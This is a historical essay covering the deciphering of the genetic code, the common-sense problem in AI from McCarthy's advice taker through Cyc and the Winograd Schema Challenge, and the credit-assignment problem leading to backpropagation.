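Brenner's 1957 proof needed less data. A triplet in an overlapping code shares two bases with the next one, so only four different triplets can follow it. An amino acid with more than four different successors must therefore have at least two triplets, one with more than eight must have at least three, and so on. Brenner counted the neighbours in the known sequences and found that the amino acids would need more triplets than the 64 that exist.

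He had pooled proteins from different species, so the proof held only if all of them use the same code. Mutations soon provided evidence that did not depend on this assumption. *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins* (Crick, Barnett and colleagues, 1961) cites experiments in which nitrous acid altered bases in the tobacco mosaic virus. Usually only one amino acid changed, whereas in an overlapping code one altered base should generally change three adjacent amino acids.

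### A code without commas

If triplets do not overlap, something must show where each one begins. In *Comma-less Codes* (1956), Crick, Griffith and Orgel mentioned that the cell might start at one end and fill each position in turn. They had no evidence for or against this, so they explored another possibility, in which only the correct reading makes sense. They circulated the idea to the RNA Tie Club, a correspondence group that Gamow had founded with one member for each amino acid, and published it in 1957.

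Call a triplet that stands for an amino acid a word. In a comma-free code, whenever two words stand side by side, neither of the triplets that straddle the join may be a word. The authors also assumed that any amino acid can follow any other. These two conditions limit the dictionary severely (RNA has uracil, U, where DNA has thymine):

1. AAA cannot be a word. If it were, a protein with that amino acid twice in a row would have the message AAAAAA, and a shifted reading would find AAA again. The same applies to CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets.
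2. These 60 fall into 20 groups of three. Moving the first base of a triplet to the end gives the next member of its group, as in ACG, CGA and GAC.
3. Each group can supply at most one word. If ACG is a word, ACGACG is a possible message, and it contains both CGA and GAC in shifted positions.

The dictionary can therefore hold at most 20 words. This does not prove that a dictionary of 20 exists, because words from different groups might still interfere with one another. The paper gives a simple rule that avoids this. It puts the bases in alphabetical order and accepts a triplet if its second base comes later than its first and its third does not come later than its second. There are 2 such triplets with C in the middle, 6 with G and 12 with U, which makes 20.

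```
Correct reading:    A C C | A G A     both are words
Shifted by one:       C C   A         not a word
Shifted by two:         C   A G       not a word
```

A reading shifted by one base starts with the last two bases of a word, which are never in ascending alphabetical order, whereas a word's first two bases always are. A reading shifted by two bases ends with the first two bases of the next word, which are always in ascending order, whereas a word's last two bases never are. Neither reading can therefore be a word.

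The derivation yields the number 20 without assuming it, which made a coincidence seem unlikely. The note still presents the result cautiously, as one that might conceivably have biological importance, "but in any case it makes a nice problem". It opens with a warning from Francis Bacon that nature is far subtler than argument.

Golomb and two colleagues took up the mathematics at Delbrück's suggestion. They showed that no message written in a 20-word comma-free code could repeat a base more than three times in a row. Researchers later found runs of four and even five in DNA. A run of five is easy to interpret because it contains a complete triplet of one base wherever the reading starts. The code also assigned exactly one triplet to each amino acid, which made it hard to explain why the proportions of the bases vary greatly between microorganisms while the proportions of their amino acids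 vary only moderately.

### Crick's adaptors

In the note *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis*, Crick (1955) criticised Gamow and also made a much better prediction. Some amino acids differ only in the shape of a greasy side chain, and Crick could find nothing on a nucleic acid that would distinguish them. Nucleic acids do have a specific pattern of sites for hydrogen bonds, so he suggested that each amino acid first joins a small adaptor molecule, which pairs with the bases of the message. A separate enzyme for each amino acid would attach it to the right adaptor.

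Few people believed the adaptor hypothesis. Watson wrote back that he disliked adaptors. Brenner remembered biochemists at a 1956 meeting in London objecting that they would already have found the twenty enzymes if they existed.

In Boston, Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik were finding the molecules that the adaptor hypothesis predicted. They followed radioactive amino acids through extracts of rat liver, without any theory of the code to guide them. In 1955 they reported enzymes that activate amino acids, and in 1957 a small RNA, now called transfer RNA, that carries the amino acids into protein. Hoagland first heard of the adaptor hypothesis from Watson at the end of 1956, and saw at once that it explained his results.

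Crick was slower to recognise his own adaptor. He had imagined a molecule with about three bases, and transfer RNA had about sixty. He suggested that the enzymes cut it into smaller pieces, and the Boston laboratory looked for these pieces until 1960 without finding any. Crick had predicted the right kind of molecule, but his prediction did little to help anyone find it. Fry found no record of an experiment testing the adaptor hypothesis before the discovery of transfer RNA.

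### An artificial message

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, at the National Institutes of Health, began by asking what a bacterial extract needs to make protein. *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli upon RNA Prepared from Ribosomes*, which they submitted in March 1961, reported that the extract needs RNA of high molecular weight even when ribosomes, the particles on which cells assemble proteins, are present. This gave them a way to test any RNA. They ground up *E. coli*, removed the debris, destroyed the DNA with an enzyme and ran the extract in advance, so that it made little protein unless they added more RNA.

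Nirenberg and Matthaei found that RNA from yeast and from the tobacco mosaic virus both stimulated protein synthesis in bacterial extract. They also tried artificial RNA with only one kind of base. According to Sharrer, in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*, Matthaei put poly-U, a chain made only of uracil, into twenty tubes on 27 May 1961, each holding bacterial extract and a different radioactive amino acid. Only the ribosomes from the phenylalanine tube were strongly radioactive.

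Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961), in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli upon Naturally Occurring...*, measured how much radioactive phenylalanine ended up in protein:

| RNA added | Counts per minute per milligram of protein |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Poly-U | 39,800 |
| Poly-A | 50 |
| Poly-C | 38 |
| Poly-U mixed with poly-A | 60 |

Poly-U and poly-A wind around each other, so the last row suggests that the message has to be a single strand. Poly-U had little effect on 17 other amino acids. When eleven of them were tested together, the count rose from 276 to 899. Part of that rise was probably leucine, since several laboratories later found that poly-U causes small amounts of it to be incorporated. The reaction needed ribosomes and a source of energy, and drugs that block protein synthesis reduced it. The product also behaved like a pure chain of phenylalanine, dissolving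 in a mixture of hydrogen bromide and acetic acid but in almost none of the other solvents tested.

Nirenberg and Matthaei did not claim to know how many bases make a word, but this hardly mattered for the comma-free code. Such a code must exclude words of any length above one that repeat a single base, because they can be misread. In a note added in proof, Nirenberg and Matthaei reported that poly-C directs the incorporation of proline, so a second forbidden sequence also specified an amino acid.

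The experiment worked because ribosomes can translate artificial RNA. Theorists had not expected this, because most people thought each ribosome carried its own permanent instructions. The National Library of Medicine's *Deciphering the Genetic Code, 1958-1966* describes how Brenner and others concluded that a ribosome can make any protein, depending on which messenger RNA passes through it. Biochemists had overlooked messenger RNA because cells contain so little of it and use it so briefly.

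### Reading in threes

Crick, Leslie Barnett, Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin used genetics to find the length of a word. They studied a gene that a phage needs in order to grow on one strain of *E. coli* but not on another, which makes loss of the gene's function easy to detect. The dye proflavin produces mutations that nearly always destroy this function completely. The group supposed that it adds or removes a base, and that the cell reads the gene in groups from a fixed starting point. One extra base would then put every later group out of step. The same happens to an English sentence made of three-letter words:

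```
Original:                THE BIG DOG BIT THE OLD CAT
One added:               THE XBI GDO GBI TTH EOL DCA T
One added, one removed:  THE XBI GDO BIT THE OLD CAT
Three added:             THE XBI XGD XOG BIT THE OLD CAT
```

The group called their first mutant "plus" and looked for second mutations nearby that restored the gene's function, which they called "minus". They then looked for mutations that corrected the minus ones, and eventually had about eighty mutants. The theory predicts that two plus mutations together, or two minus, should leave the gene inactive, and all 14 such pairs did. A plus and a minus should usually restore it, except where the misread stretch between them contains a triplet that the cell cannot use. The group predicted that 19 of 28 untested pairs would work and 9 would fail, and was right about all of them. Finally, they put three mutations of the same sign into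 one gene. In all six cases, the gene worked again at least partly, as it should if words have three bases.

Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, points out that researchers sequenced several of the mutants in 1987 and found that one "minus" mutation was an insertion of two bases. The group had combined it with two single deletions, so the total change was +2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which would restore the reading whatever the word length. However, the same mutation also restored the gene when combined with a single insertion, for a total of three added bases, which supports a triplet code. Brenner compared the theory to a "house of cards" because people had to accept all of its parts together. Later results supported it. In his 1962 Nobel lecture, Crick reported that a gene with six plus mutations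 worked, while genes with four or five did not.

These experiments also counted against Crick's own comma-free code. In that code 44 of the 64 triplets are meaningless, so a shifted reading should soon reach one of them. Instead, long shifted stretches were often readable. The group concluded that most triplets probably have a meaning and that several can specify the same amino acid. They also concluded that reading starts at a fixed point, a possibility that Crick, Griffith and Orgel had set aside in 1956.

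### Filling in the table

The 1961 paper said the code might be solved "within a year", but it took about five. Nirenberg's group and Severo Ochoa's group in New York began by making RNA from random mixtures of bases. A mixture of U and C, for example, produced proteins containing phenylalanine, serine, leucine and proline. By varying the proportions, the groups could estimate which bases a triplet contained, but not their order.

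The early results contained mistakes. Every triplet in the first tables included U, mainly because hardly anyone had tested RNA without it. Poly-A seemed to produce nothing, so Golomb counted AAA as nonsense in April 1962. By the end of that year, Ochoa's group had shown that poly-A produces chains of lysine. Earlier tests had missed them because the acid normally used to precipitate proteins for measurement leaves lysine chains in solution.

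Golomb calculated that specifying the whole genetic code takes 64 × log₂ 21, or about 281 bits, because each of the 64 triplets stands for one of 20 amino acids or for nothing. Experiments had supplied roughly 80 of those bits. He proposed filling the gaps by assuming that the code is economical or optimal in some way, and then testing the results. Crick, by contrast, argued in his Nobel lecture that if the code was partly the result of historical accidents, guessing made little sense and researchers should prove each triplet independently.

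Researchers worked out the code Crick's way. In 1964 Nirenberg and Philip Leder found that a single RNA triplet is enough to make a ribosome bind the matching transfer RNA, together with its amino acid, so they could test triplets one at a time. Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory made long RNA chains with known repeating sequences. Golomb had suggested such an experiment in 1962. UAUAUA can only split into alternating UAU and AUA, which he thought might yield alternating tyrosine and isoleucine, and these triplets do code for those amino acids. The finished table assigns 61 triplets to amino acids, with between one and six for each, and the other three end the protein chain.

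### Why the right number misled

The number 20 was so easy to obtain that matching it was weak evidence for a code. Golomb called it a "persistent curse" of the subject that almost any extra constraint reduces 64 triplets to 20 classes. Ignoring the order of the bases also gives 20, since there are 4 combinations with all three bases alike, 12 with exactly two alike and 4 with all three different. This code, Gamow's diamonds and the comma-free code contradict one another, so at least two of them had to be wrong, although all three gave 20. Crick had written in 1955 that the number 20 "may be simply an accident".

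The comma-free derivation is mathematically correct. It explains how a cell could find the right triplets without counting from one end, but cells do count from a fixed point. The lack of evidence for counting was a reason to investigate whether cells count, but not a reason to think it unlikely.

The theories' premises help explain which ones lasted, but testability does not, because all of them made predictions that could fail. Crick derived adaptors from what he knew about the shapes and bonds of real molecules. Brenner's proof used known protein sequences and covered every overlapping triplet code at once, so he did not have to guess the right one. The frameshift group inferred the length of a code word from the results of crosses. The comma-free code relied on an assumption about how a sensible code ought to work.

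The assignments were unlikely to follow from such an assumption, because they depend on which enzyme attaches which amino acid to which transfer RNA, and evolution can alter these molecules. Hayes notes in *Ode to the Code* that some protozoa, bacteria and parts of cells use slightly different codes. The table has some order, since triplets for the same amino acid tend to be similar, but nobody could have worked out the table from the numbers 4 and 20. By the verdicts set out earlier, theorists had named the right problem but were mistaken about what kind of solution it would have.

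Theory did help attract people to the problem. Nirenberg, Matthaei and colleagues, in *Approximation of genetic code via cell-free protein synthesis directed by template RNA*, credited Gamow's code with stimulating much interest, and Crick thought people would have neglected the problem without Gamow. But the method that solved it came from cancer research. Zamecnik had started measuring protein synthesis to compare cancerous tissue with normal tissue. His colleague Philip Siekevitz developed the liver extract for that work and published it in 1952. Nine years later, Nirenberg and Matthaei used his procedure to wash and count the protein that their extracts made.

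## Common sense as the barrier to artificial intelligence, 1959 to the 2020s

While biologists were working out the genetic code, computer scientists named common sense as a barrier to artificial intelligence. Their programs could prove theorems in logic and play checkers, but lacked everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen. For decades, many researchers expected to supply this knowledge by writing facts in a formal language and having a machine reason from them. Language models now handle much of what these researchers meant by common sense, although nobody entered the facts one by one.

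### A trip to the airport

In *Programs with Common Sense*, a talk he gave in late 1958, McCarthy (1960) proposed a program called the advice taker. Users would improve its behaviour by telling it facts, without having to know how it worked. He defined a program with common sense as one that worked out, without prompting, a wide enough range of the direct consequences of what it already knew and anything a user told it. He hoped such programs would eventually learn from experience, but thought a program could learn only the kinds of things that somebody could also tell it.

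His example was a man who sits at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. In plain English, the advice taker would start from premises like these:

```
Facts:   I am at my desk. The desk and the car are at home.
         Home and the airport are in the county.
Rules:   If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.
         I can walk from any place at home to any other.
         If I am at the car, I can drive between places in the county.
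Goal:    I want to be at the airport.
Output:  Walk from the desk to the car.
```

The program has to plan the walk before the drive because the driving rule applies only to someone who is at the car. McCarthy deliberately left out the fact that one can drive from home to the airport. A county with n places would need n(n−1)/2 such sentences, or 499,500 for a thousand places, and nobody remembers that many. One general rule replaces them all, which was much of the appeal of logic.

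The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, was in the audience and said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that the conclusion did not follow from the premises. A taxi might be cheaper, and the right choice also depends on when the flight leaves and how fast the car goes. Including all such considerations would make the argument many orders of magnitude more complex. He thought the decisive question was how a machine that stored millions of facts would find the few it needed.

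McCarthy agreed that a practical program would need a more complex model. But he thought the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and he predicted that solving them would make the complexity easy to add. Later work tested this prediction.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, illustrated what machines lacked with a story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Every reader chooses the enclosure because readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, knowledge that no dictionary or translation program contained.

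Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched research on machine translation, had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel called this an old prejudice and said it holds only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. When colleagues suggested giving the machine that knowledge too, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, he argued, because people also infer facts when they need them. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had seriously proposed a way for machines to make such inferences.

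Unlike most people who name a barrier, Bar-Hillel wanted researchers to leave it alone, because he considered it many orders of magnitude harder to overcome than the problem of building useful aids for translators. He admitted that a whole scientific article might not contain a single sentence like his example. But as long as some texts did, a human editor would have to check the output, so he thought researchers might as well design for human editors from the start.

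Bar-Hillel's claim that good translation requires knowledge of the world has held up well. But he was wrong that no "existing or imaginable program" could interpret the sentence correctly, since current language models do so easily. Weaver was also closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel allowed, because Bar-Hillel considered only the text that the machine was translating. A machine can't learn the size of a playpen from the words around "pen", but it can learn it, at least indirectly, from a large enough collection of other texts.

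### Saying what stays the same

McCarthy's approach soon met a more precise difficulty. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes were trying to prove, from formal premises, that one person could telephone another. They had to add the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They called the general difficulty the frame problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the problem with two rules. Painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a certain place puts it there. Suppose an object in the house is red, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. But the two rules logically imply only that it is in the garden, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

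The obvious remedy is to add sentences, called frame axioms, that specify what each action leaves unchanged. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. Real settings need far more of these axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out that picking things up, opening a door and using the phone also leave an object's colour unchanged. With M actions and N properties there are MN combinations, and in nearly all of them the action does not affect the property.

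People seem to rely on a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Someone who learns that an object fell into a pot of paint on its way to the garden has to withdraw the conclusion that its colour is unchanged. Researchers therefore invented logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, but these had problems too. In the best-known example, from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and fires at a victim. Under one natural way of formalising the rule, either the victim dies, or the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Both outcomes involve equally few changes, so the logic does not determine which one occurs.

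In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that ordinary logic is enough in many cases if the sentences are organised by property. He wrote one sentence for each property, listing everything that can change it. For colour, it would be:

```
x has colour c after an action if and only if
     the action was painting x colour c,
or   x had colour c before, and the action was not
     painting x a different colour.
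```

The second condition covers every action that doesn't affect colour, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The table shows how much this saves if each action changes exactly one property. Reiter's sentences replace both the effect rules and the frame axioms.

| Actions | Properties | Effect rules | Frame axioms | Reiter's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 190 | 20 |
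| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 99,900 | 1,000 |

The saving depends on the words "if and only if", which assert that the list of causes is complete. Anyone who left out the pot of paint has to rewrite the sentence for colour. Indirect effects, such as a spoon moving with the cup it is in, need further work. The title of Reiter's paper accordingly qualifies "a simple solution" with "(sometimes)". Others have since extended the methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

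McCarthy had said that this kind of success would make greater complexity easy to add. It removed an obstacle for people who use logic to describe actions, but no program with broad common sense followed. Systems of this kind continued to work best in narrow domains where the designer knew in advance which facts could matter.

### Knowing what is relevant

Bar-Hillel's question about how to find the right facts was still open. Philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, adopted the name "frame problem" for a broader version of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot has to update its belief about where the cup is, and perhaps about a spoon in the cup, but not about the temperature of the room. If it knows as much as a person, it cannot re-examine every belief each time it moves. It could check only the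 relevant ones, but relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup is now ready to fill, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf underneath is now exposed.

Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast retrieval does not solve it. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that both are relevant. Reiter's method does not help either, because it shows how to work out whether a given property has changed, but not which properties to check. One reply is that people also overlook consequences, so a machine could use rough rules and accept some mistakes. Fodor answered that this does not explain how to choose the rules.

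Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, described the philosophical objections as "merely superficially related" to the technical problem. The broader problem mainly threatens the view that the mind works by drawing inferences from a large store of sentences.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, thought this picture of the mind was the mistake. Suppose a program recognises its situation by picking out the relevant features. To know which features are relevant, it has to recognise the broader situation, which again requires picking out relevant features, without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they never start from isolated facts. Their familiarity with how things behave already makes some things stand out. Giving a machine more facts would therefore only give it more to sort through.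 If he was right, the problem would disappear once researchers gave up that picture of the mind.

In the 1980s and 1990s Rodney Brooks built robots that had no central store of facts. Dreyfus said they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. He put more hope in Walter Freeman's theory of brain dynamics and in Martin Heidegger's philosophy.

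Language models support Dreyfus's criticism of rule-based AI. They usually pick out what matters in an open-ended conversation, though nobody has given them explicit rules of relevance. They support his proposed alternative less well, because they learned mostly from text and have no body, and their designers did not need Heidegger's philosophy or Freeman's neuroscience to build them.

### Entering common sense by hand

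Many AI researchers drew the opposite lesson, that their programs knew too little. By the early 1980s, expert systems had made this lack of knowledge a commercial problem. To build one, a programmer interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped create some of the first expert systems at Stanford, called this slow step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The finished systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly outside their speciality. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) reports that a program once diagnosed Douglas Lenat's Chevrolet with measles.

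Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to remove both problems at once. He and his colleagues argued that the two had the same cause. When people run out of specialist knowledge, they fall back on general knowledge or on analogies with distant subjects. A doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. A program with no general knowledge can do neither, which makes it brittle.

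The same lack makes entering new knowledge slow. People usually learn something new by finding something similar that they already know and noting the differences. Programmers could likewise add an entry by copying a similar one and editing it, but a system with a few hundred entries seldom contains a close match. Each addition should become easier as the knowledge base grows, and Cyc would increasingly suggest the analogies itself.

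The team began with encyclopedia articles, and soon found that what the articles left out mattered more than what they contained. Understanding the first article, three sentences about coke (the fuel), required knowing that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless the product is worth more than the materials. To understand "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened", a reader must know that Wellington was still alive and that news of famous people travels. Lenat (1995) gave more examples, such as "You have to be awake to eat", and wrote that there were "a million more like them", too obvious to publish even in children's books.

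The 1985 plan was unusually specific:

- In the first few years, the researchers would encode one article of each of about 400 kinds. This would take about 10,000 entries, half of them common sense.
- Lightly trained staff would then enter the rest of a one-volume encyclopedia, about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At a paragraph a day, this would take about 150 person-years.
- Each new article at first required dozens of new common-sense entries. After a few thousand articles, the team expected this to fall to one new entry for every ten articles.
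- The whole effort would last about a decade, and products would follow in the second half of the 1990s.

Lenat and colleagues also said they would "rethink the entire project" if the 400 kinds of article remained out of reach after a few years. Few people who name a barrier commit themselves so clearly. Their test of whether Cyc was useful was much weaker, because if connecting it to other programs did not improve those programs, its builders could say Cyc was still too small, however large it was.

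MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for use. Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, a history based on archival research, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. Lenat gave the same figure of 30 million in the title of his article *Creating a 30-Million-Rule System*, which is included in a notice of his death on the PlanetKR mailing list. The 2,000 person-years are about thirteen times the 150 estimated in 1985, though that estimate covered only the encyclopedia.

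Cyc ended up with far more entries than the 1985 plan called for, so its failure can't be explained by its builders stopping too early. Lenat had expected that, once it contained enough knowledge, Cyc would learn by reading and eventually run its own experiments. Yuxi Liu found repeated predictions that this stage was close and no sign that Cyc ever reached it. If existing knowledge makes new knowledge cheaper to add, the cost of each assertion should have fallen as Cyc grew. It did fall about sevenfold, from about five dollars until 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015, but many industries achieve as much through ordinary practice, and some of the later assertions may have been easier to write. Outsiders could not check much more than this, because Cycorp, the company that owned Cyc, kept most of the system private and did not enter it in public tests.

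### A test that seemed to need common sense

In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test open to anyone. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, several of whom helped create the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine has to identify what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

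Each question comes from such a pair of sentences, identical except for a word or two. This defeats any trick that ignores the changed word. A program that always picks the nearer noun will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50 percent. The designers also banned pairs that word associations could settle. They would not accept a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Ernest Davis wrote most of the collection, at about three pairs an hour. The standard set has 273 sentences.

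The only formal contest, in 2016, used 60 similar pronoun problems, mostly from published writing. The best of six programs scored 58 percent, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. Most of the other entrants had written down the knowledge needed for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original set to 2018, after which scores rose very quickly.

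| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry, on the 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | First system above chance on the original set | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Language model with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Larger language model with similar extra training | 90.1% |
| For comparison | People | About 95% |

The successful systems had learned from very large amounts of text and had not been programmed with facts about how trophies fit into suitcases. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that passing the test does not show common sense after all. They had some good evidence, so their conclusion shouldn't be dismissed as moving the goalposts. Another group had found that simple word patterns settle 37 of the 273 sentences. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that lenient scoring, leftover clues and leaks from the training text had all inflated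 the results, and that scores dropped significantly once they corrected for these. Douglas Hofstadter had also warned Davis in 2011 that a prize would attract clever engineers who would crack this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

If the models had only learned a trick for pronouns, they should have kept failing at other tasks that need everyday knowledge. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues could still list many such failures, including nonsensical answers from language models, but those models were much weaker than today's. The flaws in the test are still a good reason to distrust the 2019 scores, but they no longer support the view that learning from text yields only narrow tricks.

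### The remaining case for explicit knowledge

Some researchers still want to write common sense down. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus said that getting machines to represent and reason about it "still must be done". A workshop of more than 50 researchers reached a similar view in 2025. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) proposes an open collection of knowledge that people can inspect and verify, with modules that engineers could install as easily as a software library. Language models would help draft the entries, and people would check them.

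Chaudhri and colleagues concede that programs now do well at many of the tasks Lenat had planned for Cyc, including translation and understanding speech, and that programs do well on Winograd's sentences without any explicit common sense. Even Google's knowledge graph, a large commercial database of facts, mostly records relationships between particular people, places and organisations and leaves out everyday knowledge. In 1995 Lenat asked how far users would get with something simpler than Cyc and said that experience would settle the question, but Chaudhri and colleagues consider it still open.

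Their strongest argument is that language models are unreliable because their knowledge is implicit, so nobody can guarantee when a model will use it. That matters for calculating income tax or checking whether a claim is false. They also say that robotics teams still build the necessary world knowledge from scratch for each project. Some of their other examples are weaker. They point out that people beat chatbots at arithmetic because people use rules, but a chatbot can use a calculator, which needs no store of common sense. The workshop was also about building a knowledge resource, so it was likely to attract people who already wanted one.

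The case for such a resource has therefore changed since 1985. Lenat thought that machines could not become broadly intelligent without explicit common sense. Chaudhri and colleagues mostly argue that explicit knowledge would make capable machines easier to check and trust, which could be true even if Lenat was wrong.

McCarthy, Bar-Hillel and Lenat were right that machines needed everyday knowledge. If their question was how to give machines that knowledge, researchers have largely answered it, in a form none of the three expected. But McCarthy's "key problem" of 1983 was to extend our understanding of common-sense facts and methods, and the field made progress without solving it. Engineers can now build a program that takes "pen" to mean a playpen, but they usually can't say which facts it relied on or how it selected them.

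## Learning, scale and the missing ingredient of AI, 1961 to 2026

Language models learned their everyday knowledge, and machine learning had its own barrier. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, who had started an AI group at MIT with McCarthy, called it the credit-assignment problem. A machine makes many internal choices before it succeeds or fails, and a learner has to work out which of them to reward. This was a real obstacle, and solving it for one kind of machine made modern AI possible. Later researchers named other missing ingredients, such as causal reasoning, symbols and the ability to keep learning. AI has since advanced a great deal, mostly without these ingredients in the form those researchers called for.

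### A million decisions

Minsky imagined a machine that makes a million decisions during a game of chess and then learns only that it has won. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit can work if the decisions are nearly independent, but in difficult problems they are not. His cautionary example was a learning machine that R. M. Friedberg had simulated in the late 1950s. It generated random programs of 64 instructions. Whenever a program succeeded, the machine became more likely to use each of its instructions in the same place again. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than chance would have. An instruction is only good in combination with others, so rewarding instructions separately mostly rewards the wrong thing.

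Arthur Samuel's checkers program did better because it could learn at every move instead of only at the end of the game. It estimated the value of a position, looked several moves ahead, estimated again, and learned from the difference between the two estimates. Minsky wanted more learning of this kind, along with subgoals and training that starts easy and gets harder. He doubted that statistical learning through many small adjustments would be central to intelligent machines.

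### What a single layer cannot do

The first learning networks could assign credit only because they were simple. Ananthaswamy notes in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?* that Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and Bernard Widrow's ADALINE, both from the late 1950s, had a single layer. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold, so every weight acts directly on the output. When the output is wrong, the learning rule adjusts the weights of the inputs that were on, raising them if the output should have been on and lowering them if it should have been off.

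Such a network cannot compute even "exclusive or" (XOR), which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t:

```
Both inputs off, output off:     0 is not above t, so t is at least 0
Only input 1 on, output on:      a is above t
Only input 2 on, output on:      b is above t
Both inputs on, output off:      a + b is not above t
```

Adding the two middle lines shows that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, a + b is also greater than t, which contradicts the last line. So no weights meet all these conditions, and training cannot produce any that do.

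Adding a hidden layer, meaning units between the inputs and the output, removes the difficulty. One hidden unit switches on if at least one input is on, and another switches on only if both are. The output unit subtracts the second from the first.

| Inputs | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

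In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results about perceptrons with fixed detectors, each covering part of an image, and one layer of learned weights on top. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots in an image is odd or even only if it has a single detector that covers all the dots. XOR is the case with two dots. They also showed that if the detectors have a fixed maximum size, the perceptron can't tell whether a figure is all in one piece once the image is large enough.

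These theorems are correct, but they do not cover networks that learn their own detectors. Minsky and Papert wrote that it was only their "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Many readers did not separate the judgment from the proofs and took the book to show that neural networks were a dead end.

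### Passing the error back

Anyone who understands XOR can design the hidden units by hand, but a machine has to learn them without being told what each hidden unit should have done. Backpropagation solves this by working out how much the final error would change if each weight changed slightly. This requires hidden units that respond smoothly, because with a sharp on-off threshold, a slight change in a weight usually has no effect.

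Suppose an input of 1 produces a response of 0.6 in a hidden unit, and that response is multiplied by a weight of 2. The output is 1.2 instead of the correct 1.0. At this point, the hidden unit's response rises at a rate of 0.24 per unit of extra input.

```
Error at the output:               1.2 - 1.0          = 0.2
Blame for the second weight:       0.2 x 0.6          = 0.12
Blame passed to the hidden unit:   0.2 x 2            = 0.4
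Blame for the first weight:        0.4 x 0.24 x 1     = 0.096
```

The procedure then lowers each weight in proportion to its blame. In a deeper network, it repeats the third step layer by layer, back to the inputs. One backward pass computes the blame for every weight and takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, whereas testing a million weights one at a time would take about a million forward passes.

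Seppo Linnainmaa published the calculation behind backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for networks a few years later. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams persuaded many more people by showing that hidden units trained this way come to represent useful features. Backpropagation answers Minsky's question by calculating how much each internal step contributed to the outcome. Minsky had identified the right problem, but he expected another kind of solution and distrusted learning that relies on a huge number of small adjustments, as backpropagation does.

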